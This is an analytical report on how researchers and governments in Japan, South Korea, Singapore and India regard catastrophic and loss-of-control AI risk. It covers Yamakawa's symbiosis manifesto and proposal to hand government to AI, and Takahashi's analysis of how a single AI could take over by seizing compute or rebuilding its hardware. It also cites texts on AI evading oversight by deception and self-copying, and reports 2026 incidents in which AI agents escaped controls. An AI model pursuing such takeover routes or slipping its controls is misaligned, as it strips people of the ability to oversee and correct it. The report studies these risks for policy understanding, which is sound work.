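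Yamakawa's Japanese paper *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity", 2024) gives the moral side of the argument. He thinks ethical consistency would require people to recognise the dignity and sovereignty of advanced AI if it came to respond to its circumstances with something like pain or discomfort. He criticises current alignment research for assuming that a superintelligence will remain a tool, and prefers "mutual alignment", in which people and the AI adjust to each other. He suggests that an AI that thinks like a person but almost as fast as a superintelligence could act as an interpreter between them.

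By July 2025 this had become a political programme with four parts:

- **Machine ethics:** techniques that lead AI systems to develop, on their own, ethical rules that are favourable to people.
- **An AI immune system:** trustworthy AI systems that watch for rogue ones and contain them.
- **A treaty:** an international framework under which people and AI systems would defend each other.
- **Human organisations:** decentralised groups that AI systems trust and that would help to lead a transition from human government to shared government, and finally to government by AI.

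The last part would alarm many people who signed the extinction statement with him. The Singapore Consensus counts passively handing over control to AI as a form of losing control, and Yamakawa proposes to hand it over deliberately. He sees danger both in doing this and in keeping things as they are. He believes that people on their own may not survive nuclear weapons and other destructive technologies, and that friendly AI could manage these better.

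Yamakawa had gone even further in a 2023 preprint with Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who now sits on the UN panel. They argued that life would last longer if a society of self-replicating digital life took over from today's organic one. They said the human race would also have a better chance of lasting, but "in its information and activities". That phrase might cover an archive of human culture that machines kept running after the last person had died, which most people would call extinction.

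They later withdrew the paper from the journal they had submitted it to. When Yamakawa reworked the first half for a conference in 2024, he gave more weight to how the research could help humanity survive. He did not say why they had withdrawn the paper.

The collaboration also shows that a missing signature is weak evidence of a scientist's views. Matsuo does not appear on the 2023 lists, but he co-authored a paper with "existential risk" among its keywords. It is unclear whether he still agrees with the paper.

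### Does symbiosis assume that control works?

On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It says humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for people and AI systems to live in symbiosis, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, contrasts this approach with the "guardrails" and "alignment" that dominate Western discussion and warns that relying on those alone could threaten civilisation.

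The most damaging objection came from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. The commenter wrote that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require people to solve the alignment or control problem first, because otherwise the system would sooner or later do something catastrophic.

Another commenter answered that the manifesto doesn't promise equality and implies more spending on alignment. It also encourages people to prepare for the case where control fails. The commenter suggests that a superintelligence might be partly aligned, neither devoted to people nor indifferent to them, and then good institutions and habits of cooperation might well determine the outcome. This is the best defence of the project, but it is narrower than the announcement, which offers a future where people and AI systems pursue well-being "on equal terms".

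The proposals run into the problem they are meant to solve. An immune system made of AI would work only if its AIs didn't join the ones they were guarding against, so somebody would first have to know how to build a reliable AI. A treaty would have to give the stronger party a reason to keep it. When somebody in the Tokyo audience asked what people could offer AI, Yamakawa replied that biological societies have built up robustness and redundancy over long periods, and that AI systems could use this as a model. That may be true, but once a superintelligence had copied the model, it would no longer need the societies it learned from.

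Participants at the event discussed why support for symbiosis between humans and AI had been slow to grow. They acknowledged that people who expect AI to overtake humanity within a very short time find symbiosis unrealistic, since one side would dominate. They also blamed instinctive fear and the belief, strong in Christian cultures, that humans are meant to rule the world. The first explanation is a real objection to the plan, and it isn't answered by the other two, which only explain why people might dislike the plan.

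They also mentioned that employees of AI companies may agree with the manifesto in private but find it hard to sign, because their employers officially describe AI as a tool to enrich people's lives. If so, lists of signatories leave out some of those who work closest to the technology.

The manifesto has some institutional support. Yamakawa (2026) announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* that ALIGN had created a chapter for the work on 1 January 2026. Its council includes academics from Keio, Hokkaido, Kyoto and Kobe universities, in fields from the philosophy of law to wearable computing. Council members presumably share the aim of symbiosis, but that doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

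### What would one AI need to take over?

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) asks what would have to be true for a dominant AI to exist, whereas Yamakawa asks how people could live with one. Takahashi first presented the paper in Japanese in June 2018, five years before the extinction statement.

| Scenario | What happens | What leads there |
|---|---|---|
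| Upper bound | AI never learns to act without human instructions | Building more autonomous systems proves impossible or too expensive |
| Ecosystem | Many AI systems depend on one another, and people depend on them | AI becomes autonomous, but its abilities level off before any one system can dominate |
| Multipolar | One system could dominate but none has done so | Treaties, rivalry or other outside forces hold the strongest systems back |
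| Singleton | One superintelligence dominates all others | It overcomes every physical and competitive limit |

In the singleton scenario, one AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi defines the term more precisely, saying that an AI has such an advantage when it can effectively counter every move its opponents could make.

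He then looks for limits that might stop this, starting with energy. Erasing one bit must use at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern computer needs about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch, which is about 3,500 times as much, although Takahashi rounds the figure up to 10,000. The human brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He puts the theoretical minimum for a comparable computer calculation near 10⁻¹⁸ joules. So the laws of physics allow an ordinary device with the computing power of a brain, but going far beyond that on conventional digital hardware would take a lot of energy.

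Time is a harder limit. Improving hardware requires testing new materials and devices, and an experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies. Simulation often doesn't help, because simulating the basic properties of matter in enough detail is generally slower than observing the real process. An AI therefore couldn't develop a new generation of chips in an afternoon by reasoning alone. It could redesign its own software faster if the software divides into modules that it can improve one at a time. Takahashi considers it untested whether anyone can build human-level intelligence from such modules.

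Competition adds another difficulty. To dominate its rivals, an AI must predict what they will do and what will follow, and the computation this takes often rises steeply with the number of variables. If each additional variable doubled the work, an AI with 1,000 times the computing power of its nearest rival could handle only about ten more variables. Takahashi concludes that being a little faster or cleverer is not enough, and that a secure lead would take orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else has.

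Seizing more computers doesn't fully solve this because they are in different places. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, while the human brain reacts in about 100 milliseconds. An AI could station copies of itself around the world and let them act independently, but then the copies would have to agree. Results in computer science show that a network can't guarantee both consistent information and constant availability when connections fail, and that a single failed process can prevent agreement within any fixed time.

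Takahashi sees two remaining routes to AI domination. In an outward intelligence explosion, an AI takes control of most of the world's computing resources, which requires overcoming competition and distance. In an inward one, it keeps rebuilding its own hardware until its lead grows exponentially, which requires getting around the slowness of experiments. Takahashi considers the conditions for the outward route especially stringent and leaves open when the inward route would become possible.

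He also describes how luck could override all of this. Rivals normally catch up with whoever is ahead, but an AI that happened to gain a large temporary lead might make it permanent before they did, and the world would be stuck with the result. Whether such an AI would try may depend on its design. Better predictions help with almost any goal, so autonomous systems tend to acquire resources, and Takahashi thinks the outcome may depend on whether developers can limit that tendency. Yamakawa starts from much the same premise about AI and its goals.

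Takahashi says he is identifying branch points, not predicting the future. He gives no probability for any scenario and does not discuss how people might die out. The paper therefore shows that he takes world domination by an AI seriously enough to analyse it, but not that he expects it.

For anyone worried about extinction, the main weakness in Takahashi's argument is that the obstacles he describes mostly protect AI systems from one another. An AI might be too weak to outwit rivals of similar ability and still be strong enough to overpower people, who think slowly and can't copy themselves. Safety also requires more than preventing a single system from winning. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody can switch the systems off, just as nobody could switch off the internet or the power grid today, and their collective behaviour may be unpredictable. That is already close to a loss of control,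 and it doesn't require superintelligence, since Takahashi allows for an ecosystem of systems less intelligent than people.

The upper-bound scenario has held up worst. He could reasonably leave it open in 2018, but since OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, it has been difficult to maintain that AI will never act without human instructions.

### Why present harms get more attention

Takahashi said at a conference on 30 June 2024 that Japan had paid relatively little attention to the long-term risks of AI and that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment. His slides list the subjects that did get attention: bias, harmful content, copyright, privacy, false answers, fake news and environmental costs. He contrasted these with worries he saw elsewhere in the world, including uncontrollable AI, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

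He called this a missed opportunity, because Japan has many researchers and is the only Asian member of the G7. Over the following 18 months, ALIGN aimed to make AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan. It planned to launch an introductory course on alignment that July, more than a year after the extinction statement came out. Takahashi described it as the first such course in Japanese.

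He addressed this by widening the subject, drawing a map of alignment with present and future AI along one side and single systems and whole societies along the other. The map includes both preventing harm from today's chatbots and controlling much more capable AI later. Specialists in bias and in superintelligence can therefore work in the same field without first agreeing whose problem is more urgent, but it is also harder to tell how much either group worries about extinction.

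Yusuke Hayashi, another ALIGN director, explained the lack of interest more bluntly. In *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons in AI alignment"), he argued in June 2025 that only companies and governments trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, take alignment seriously (Hayashi, 2025). He located that effort in San Francisco and in the corridor from Beijing to Shanghai. In his view, Japan couldn't build such AI itself and was concentrating on its own regulations and on learning from the United States.

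If Hayashi is right, scientists in Tokyo may be silent about extinction more because they are far from the technology than because they disagree about the danger. His explanation fits Japan's industrial position, but it can't be complete. Yoshua Bengio has made loss of control his main subject while working at a university in Montreal, and people have reason to worry about dangerous AI systems even when others build them.

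Kanai's position is harder to classify. His undated slides, *AIスタートアップと社会* ("AI start-ups and society"), are on the website of Japan's communications ministry. In them, he wrote that his company, Araya, was trying to build conscious AI and eventually general AI, and that this work raised questions about how machines become general and what consideration people owe them. He also had a commercial reason for caring about ethics. Araya helps companies adopt AI, and he feared that the spread of "inappropriate" threat arguments would make worthwhile uses harder to introduce.

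The adjective leaves room for appropriate warnings. He did not dismiss long-term problems, and he asked for more people to work on their technical side. His examples included inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people value from what they do, and designing systems that can explain their decisions. His support for research on control and his worry about alarm are both compatible with signing a short, calm sentence in 2023. The slides are undated, so nobody can tell from them whether he had changed his mind by the time he signed.

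### Tools, science fiction and distraction

Hitoshi Matsubara, a veteran Japanese researcher known for his work on shogi (Japanese chess) AI, has described colleagues who regard AI strictly as a tool. They think talk of symbiosis wrongly suggests a relationship between equals. If AI is only a tool, it has no interest in its own survival, so anyone who holds this view has reason to reject the second step of Yamakawa's argument and whatever follows from it.

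Matsubara tried to reconcile the two sides at the Tokyo event in July 2025. He said he had signed Yamakawa's manifesto "almost reflexively" because he grew up with *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's comic about a robot boy who is both a servant and a companion to people. His real-world example was shogi. When programs began to rival human players, the public reaction was so heated that researchers received threats. After the programs surpassed people completely, professionals began training with them. Sota Fujii, who at 21 became the first player to hold all eight major titles, trains with engines on a powerful computer he built himself.

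Matsubara's example is encouraging about jobs and pride, because it shows that people can live happily with a machine that beats them at shogi. It has little bearing on extinction, though. Yamakawa is worried about a machine that has its own plans, whereas a shogi program can't affect anything beyond the board and has no use for more electricity or money.

Others reject the emphasis on extinction. NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, a syndicated opinion column about Yamakawa's manifesto, called it fair to say that some of the industry's interest in far-off, science-fiction scenarios is meant to distract from lost jobs, copyright claims and broken climate promises. That suspicion is reasonable when the speaker sells AI, since a company may prefer debating distant risks to facing current lawsuits. It applies poorly to Yamakawa, who works at a university and a non-profit. The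 column still asks governments and universities for more independent research on large-scale risks.

It also reports his claim, from an interview with *Nikkei Asia*, that people in Asia find it easier to see machines as peers. An Ipsos survey seems to support him, since only 25 per cent of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. But people can be relaxed about a translation app without believing that a superintelligence would be harmless. Yamakawa regards this comfort with AI as an advantage, though it might equally explain why so few people in Japan share his fears.

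A third way to reject extinction risk is to accept superintelligence but deny that it will destroy humanity. Nakano's *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* ("Superintelligence will not destroy humanity") reviews a book along these lines for its publisher, Kodansha. The book treats superintelligence as a reason to redesign civilisation and look for principles on which people and machines can coexist. Yamakawa would agree with most of that programme, but disagrees about what happens if the redesign fails.

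These objections can't be attributed to critics in Seoul, Singapore or Bangalore, who may have quite different reasons. A researcher in India, for instance, could reject the extinction framing because it leaves out issues of poverty or language, and an argument about Astro Boy would not address that concern.

### After the incidents of 2026

Yamakawa's greeting of 1 January 2026 and the earlier texts by Takahashi and Hayashi all predate that year's security breaches, so they can't show whether the breaches changed anyone's mind. The breaches give Yamakawa's argument some support, because capable agents did get past the controls around them. But his argument concerns a system that people can no longer stop, and OpenAI was able to pause some of its training after the breaches.

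Masayoshi Son, the investor who heads SoftBank, is the best-known Japanese figure to change tone on superintelligence. He has directed nearly $65 billion into OpenAI and spent years promoting superintelligence, but at an event in Kyoto on 4 October 2026 he called it potentially "super dangerous" in the wrong hands and urged countries to work together against the threat from powerful models, according to NDTV's *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'*. He also repeated his forecast that AI and learning machines would account for at least a fifth of the world economy by 2040.

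## How do the four governments describe AI risk?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have all signed international texts that warn of catastrophic harm from AI and of systems that evade human oversight. At home, their officials write much more about growth, trust and harms that people already experience. However, India's national guidelines list loss of control among the main risks, and Japan's prime minister called loss of control a security problem in November 2026. South Korea is the only one of the four with legal safety duties aimed at the most powerful models.

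### What the governments signed together

All four governments joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. In it, the governments at the AI Safety Summit (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They thought this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

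The warning comes in the fourth paragraph, after one on the benefits of AI, one on its use in daily life, and one on bias, privacy and fairness. The order is probably a weak guide to the signatories' priorities, since they called work on the frontier risks "especially urgent" and the bias and privacy issues "critically important". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding and "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. This was a modest promise, since a government could keep it without passing a law.

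The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, a day apart, that are easy to confuse. Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), from the leaders' session on 21 May, but India did not. The declaration is mostly about cooperation and does not warn about severe risks. Its annex is about linking AI safety institutes, and India did not yet have one. India may not have been invited, since the ten countries named are the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

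On 22 May 2024, all four countries then joined a much stronger statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. The ministers recognised "severe risks" from AI that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised such risks from AI with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

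That last phrase closely resembles the red line on self-copying that scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier. The ministers' drafters may have borrowed it, or both groups may have drawn on the same research. Either way, the four governments endorsed a description of loss of control that most of the Beijing signatories would have recognised. The ministers left out the word "existential", and neither the two Seoul texts nor the Bletchley Declaration mentions extinction.

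The ministers were much vaguer about what they would do. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had a headline about 27 nations and the EU setting red lines, but noted that the statement lacked specificity. The firmest commitment was a plan to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. The ministers stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

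The joint texts are good evidence that officials in all four governments knew about these risks by May 2024 and did not object to naming them. They are weaker evidence that those officials were worried, because twenty-seven countries had to accept the same wording. A delegation that cared mainly about inclusion could sign because of the last third of the text, which is about sharing the benefits of AI fairly.

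### Japan

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act, is mainly meant to get more AI built and used. In an outline of the act, the Cabinet Office said a new law was needed because Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use" and because many citizens are concerned about AI.

The law's basic principles deal with risk in one paragraph, which lists "use for crimes, leak of personal information, copyright infringement" and other problems that disturb people's daily lives. That last category could cover almost anything, but nothing in the paragraph suggests a system that people can't switch off.

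Businesses must cooperate with government measures, but there are no fines. The government must issue guidelines, study cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and give advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links this approach to agile governance, a wider Japanese idea that rigid rules made in advance soon go out of date in a fast-moving field and may hinder innovation. The argument works well for chatbots, where officials can watch what goes wrong and adjust, but badly for a loss of control over AI, because the first serious case might be impossible to correct.

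The law also requires a national plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (人工知能基本計画, 2025) aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its list of risks covers wrong answers, discrimination, crime, over-dependence, privacy, copyright, environmental impact, false information, job losses, and cyberattacks and other threats to national security, but does not include loss of control.

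The plan does contain one concrete safety measure, which would immediately double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported this measure while the plan was still a draft. The benchmark was Britain's institute, which had more than 200 staff and an initial budget of £100 million. A subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party went further in an urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, saying that developers around the world should come to ask the Japanese institute to test their frontier models before release.

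Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had other priorities for the next version, and asked for a public and private investment roadmap by the summer, covering investment targets, regulatory reform, skills and data. By April 2026 officials were discussing six themes, including strengthening the safety institute, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper.

The draft of the second plan, from around the middle of 2026, expresses noticeably more concern. It says the risks had become more complex and more serious in only six months, mainly because of AI agents. It describes agents that could find weaknesses in software, plan an attack, carry it out and correct it without help. It also mentions chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The safety institute was to evaluate high-performance models specifically to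 deter threats to national security.

The government's drafters now described AI as moving from a tool that helps with documents to something that can make decisions and carry them out, which also bears on the dispute among Japanese researchers over whether AI is only a tool. The drafters saw this change mostly as an opportunity. Through fiscal 2040, they expected public and private investment of 23.1 trillion yen in AI for particular industries, 10.5 trillion in AI for robots and other machines, and 68 trillion in the chips they run on. The draft's chapter on governance gives no comparable figure for the institute, and neither that chapter nor the opening account of the risks mentions loss of control.

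On 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi spoke online at a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. She described loss of control (制御の喪失), together with cyberattacks and other misuse, as a new security challenge whose effects cross borders. She then posted a summary in Japanese, which ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduced. ASCII.jp explained the term much as the scientific reports do.

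This is the clearest change of language in any of the four countries since AI agents broke into outside companies in July. Japan had already accepted similar wording at Bletchley and Seoul, but this was the first time a prime minister had put it to the Japanese public in her own name. Readers of the English-language press could easily have missed the change, because the headline of Nippon.com's report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), mentions only cooperation.

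Japan's policy has changed less. Japan did not join the document on AI safety measures from the same meeting. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Takaichi said that Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules, and that it would host an AI summit soon. The review and the summit will be a better test of whether the new phrase reflects a change in policy.

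Japan's diplomacy had been ahead of its domestic texts on AI risk for years. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. Under the code, developers should check whether their models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or make copies of themselves. The AI Promotion Act, passed two years later, does not indicate that Japan had led work on such risks.

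### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the Japanese law, it is largely about supporting the AI industry. It also regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where mistakes can endanger people's lives, safety or basic rights, such as in medical devices, hiring, loans and energy supply.

A separate article applies to very large models, whatever they are used for. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the system, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The decree under the law sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations of training computation and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is.

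To see how high that is, one can use the standard rough estimate of training computation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. LG's EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion parameters and learned from about 14 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴

This is about one thirty-seventh of the threshold. The duty therefore applies first to the largest American and perhaps Chinese developers that serve Korean users, and to Korean companies only if they reach it.

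A threshold of this kind only makes sense if the concern is what a model might be able to do, since problems such as bias in a hiring program don't depend on reaching 10²⁶ operations. The Korean law therefore reflects some catastrophic-risk thinking, even though its drafters wrote about "risks" and "safety incidents" in general terms. The science ministry was more direct when it opened the country's AI safety institute in November 2024, listing technical limitations, misuse and possible loss of control over AI among the risks the institute would address.

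The maximum fine under the law is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A fine of that size does not deter a company that spends billions on a training run. The duty to report may matter more, since it gives the ministry information it could not otherwise demand.

Since July, officials have spoken mostly about falling behind. On 16 September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, responded to the American executives who had just called for slower development. He wrote that Korea "cannot afford" to slow down because "it is an entirely different matter" for a leading country to adjust its pace than for one still catching up. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) also reported his fear that countries without frontier models could lose out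 in industry, national security and future growth.

Bae sounds less dismissive in the fuller Korean account, in iNews24's *AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'* ("What AI needs is 'speed responsibility', not 'speed control'", 2026). He accepted that the debate raised serious problems, including hard-to-predict risks from high-impact AI. He wrote that developers should press the accelerator boldly but also need working brakes. In a single sentence, he promised preparations for enforcing the AI Basic Act and a project to build a Korean frontier model.

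Bae is right that a pause in Korea would do almost nothing to slow frontier AI development. But that argument covers only what Korea should do alone, and the executives were asking the leading labs to slow down together. Such an agreement might even help a country that is behind by giving it time to catch up. Bae's post, as reported, does not address this possibility.

Ha Jung-woo, who became standing vice-chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy in August, was worried that Korea could lose access to foreign AI. He warned that the United States could restrict exports of top models again at any time, as it had done with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He saw this as a reason for Korea to keep building its own AI.

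Bae and Ha both used to run corporate AI research, so a lack of expertise can't explain their priorities. Their old jobs may explain some of these priorities. Their new jobs may too, because a minister, unlike a researcher, is responsible for the country's exports.

In October the science ministry also declined to follow Washington in replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Lee (2026), in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*, traced the question to a parliamentary hearing at which Bae had used the phrase. President Trump's executive order of 29 September used "super intelligence" as a new name for the whole field, so the Korean decision was about vocabulary and is not evidence of whether officials in Seoul fear superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

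### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks that describe good practice for companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* of May 2024 has nine parts, on subjects such as accountability, data, security and labels for AI-generated content. One part covers research on safety and alignment, so the framework treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as a matter for researchers.

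The framework for AI agents that followed in January 2026 is closer to the subject. It advises companies to limit what an agent can do and access before deploying it, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls, and teach users what it can't do. It covers dangers such as agents taking unauthorised actions, leaking data or disrupting connected systems. These measures would help prevent a small loss of control inside one company, but the framework doesn't mention that anyone expects a large one.

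Prime Minister Lawrence Wong talked about AI mainly as a matter of jobs, skills and help for businesses in his August 2025 National Day Rally speech, Singapore's most important political speech of the year. One would expect that emphasis from a leader speaking to voters, and it also fits the frameworks.

Singapore's government describes AI risk differently when it addresses scientists than it does in its domestic frameworks. It funds the exchange behind the Singapore Consensus, which makes loss of control a research priority, and its officials have signed or contributed to texts about catastrophic risk. The government probably considers the danger real enough to study but too uncertain to regulate. The domestic frameworks could instead be its real view and the conferences diplomacy, since a small state gains standing by hosting Americans and Chinese together. But a government that thought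 the subject was nonsense would be unlikely to attach its name to it twice in two years.

Singapore's binding rules on AI have targeted a visible harm. In 2024 parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Government funding also favours adoption. The Digital Trust Centre, which later became Singapore's AI safety institute, started with 50 million Singapore dollars in 2022, while the 2024 budget promised more than a billion over five years for computing power, talent and industry.

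### India

Of the main domestic texts in the four countries, India's *AI Governance Guidelines* are the most explicit about loss of control. The guidelines, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025, sort AI risks into malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. They describe loss of control as something that could disrupt public order and safety, a much less severe harm than extinction.

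Balaraman Ravindran, a member of both Bengio's panel and the UN's, chaired the drafting committee. He knows the international literature, and the list of risks appears to reflect it. Because he helped write the government's position, it is hard to separate the views of Indian scientists from those of the Indian government.

One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and the committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It preferred existing laws, voluntary commitments by companies, a database of incidents and a national AI safety institute. India does have firm rules for deepfakes. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label AI-generated media and take down unlawful content within hours.

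India's budget is the best evidence of its priorities. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly 1.25 billion dollars) for the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. Computing power received the largest share, at more than 4,500 crore. Safe and trusted AI received 20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. That allocation predates the guidelines, and India may have spent more since, but the share would have to rise a long way for safety to look like a priority.

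The declaration from India's February 2026 summit in New Delhi is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Secure and trusted AI is one of its seven themes, which also include access to computing power, skills, science and economic growth. The measures are voluntary. The event's name had changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, was open about wanting a summit for countries that mostly import AI.

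Ashwini Vaishnaw, writing as host of that summit, ties AI safety to "inclusion, safety and institutional readiness" in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Inclusion concerns who benefits from AI and whose languages and needs it serves. Institutional readiness concerns whether regulators, courts and hospitals can cope with systems that others built.

This partly changes the subject, since a country could have excellent institutions and fair access to AI and still suffer if a system built abroad escaped control. But readiness also matters for extreme risks. A ministry without people who can test a model has to believe what the developer says about it, and a power company without trained engineers will be slow to notice that an AI agent is doing something strange. Vaishnaw's remarks could therefore be read as describing how a catastrophe might reach India, though he doesn't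 put it that way.

He recommends the report's findings and mentions practical approaches it highlights, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests of models, and commitments to act if a model crosses a threshold. He does not promise that India will set a threshold, and the guidelines his own ministry published three months earlier don't contain one.

The Indian and Singaporean texts all predate the breaches of July 2026, so they can't show whether officials in either country have changed their minds, as Takaichi seems to have.

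### Words, duties and money

| Government | Does it name loss of control or catastrophic harm? | How prominent is it? | What duty or budget follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together, 2023–24 | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and AI that may "evade human oversight" | One concern beside innovation and inclusion | None; plans for shared thresholds |
| Japan | Not in the AI Promotion Act; the prime minister named "loss of control" in November 2026 | Far behind growth; the law names "use for crimes" and "copyright infringement" | Duty to cooperate, no fines; safety institute to double its staff |
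| South Korea | Not directly in the AI Basic Act; the science ministry named it when opening the safety institute | Behind catching up; Korea "cannot afford" to slow down | Risk management and reporting above 10²⁶ operations; small fines |
| Singapore | Only indirectly at home, through research on "safety and alignment" | Behind adoption and trust | Voluntary frameworks; 50 million Singapore dollars for the centre that became the safety institute |
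| India | Yes: the guidelines list "loss of control" | One of six risks, under "innovation over restraint" | No new law; about 0.2 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission for safe and trusted AI |

India's guidelines mention loss of control but impose no corresponding duty, while South Korea's law imposes the duty without using the phrase. Counting mentions of catastrophic risk would therefore rank India ahead of South Korea, even though a frontier developer has more to comply with in South Korea.

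All four governments have acted faster on present harms than on future ones, but they don't necessarily care less about the future ones. An Indian regulator can quickly order an Indian platform to remove a deepfake but has no power to stop a training run in California. Limited jurisdiction is only a partial excuse, though, because a country can demand information from foreign developers that want to sell there, as Korea's law does. The excuse is weakest for Japan and India, whose markets are too large for any of these developers to ignore.

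Any government can hire people to examine the models its citizens use, so limited jurisdiction doesn't justify a small testing budget either. Britain had hired examiners on a scale that Japan's planners were still aiming for two years later.

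## Does taking part show what researchers believe?

The number of people who signed a text is weak evidence of what researchers in their country believe, because it depends as much on who heard of the text as on who agreed with it. Surveys are better evidence because they also reach people who never signed anything. In the longest-running survey series, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than others in 2023.

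### Why signatures can't measure agreement

Suppose a country has *N* AI researchers, a share *p* of them agree with a text, and a share *q* of those who agree also hear about it and sign. The number of signatures is then

*S* = *N* × *p* × *q*

Only *S* appears on a list. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers and eight signatures, as many as Japan has on the extinction statement. If half the researchers agree with the statement, then 0.16 per cent of those who agree heard of it and signed. If only 5 per cent agree, the figure is 1.6 per cent. The list would look the same in both cases. Even with an exact figure for *N*, different combinations of *p* and *q* could produce the same *S*.

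Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. A Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages that could plausibly have produced a count, assuming that people sign independently. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 for one signature and from about 3.5 to 15.8 for eight. These intervals overlap, so from the counts alone, Singapore, with one signature, and Japan, with eight, could have the same underlying average. Japan's lead over India, eight signatures to three, could also be due to chance. If each of those 11 signatures were equally likely to come from either country, a split at least that uneven would occur over a fifth of the time.

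The true ranges are probably wider still, because colleagues, such as the three signatories at KAIST, may not sign independently.

### Signatures per thousand researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey team identified 165,226 such people, invited about 100,000 of them at random, and asked those who replied where they worked. China accounted for 8 per cent of all respondents. China and India together accounted for 60 per cent of the 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, so between about 60 and 150 respondents were in India, allowing for rounding.

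If authors in India replied at the average rate, roughly 2,400 to 6,600 of the 165,226 authors are in India and about 13,000 are in China. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each had a smaller share than China, so each probably has fewer than 13,000 authors. That upper limit gives only a minimum for their signature rates.

| Where | Signatures on the extinction statement | 95% Poisson interval | Estimated authors | Signatures per 1,000 authors |
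|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8 | 3.5–15.8 | Under 13,000 | Over 0.6 |
| South Korea | 6 | 2.2–13.1 | Under 13,000 | Over 0.4 |
| India | 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 2,400–6,600 | 0.5–1.2 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.03–5.6 | Under 13,000 | Over 0.07 |
| Mainland China | 9 | 4.1–17.1 | About 13,000 | 0.7 |
| Everyone displayed | About 690 | 639–743 | 165,226 | 4.2 |

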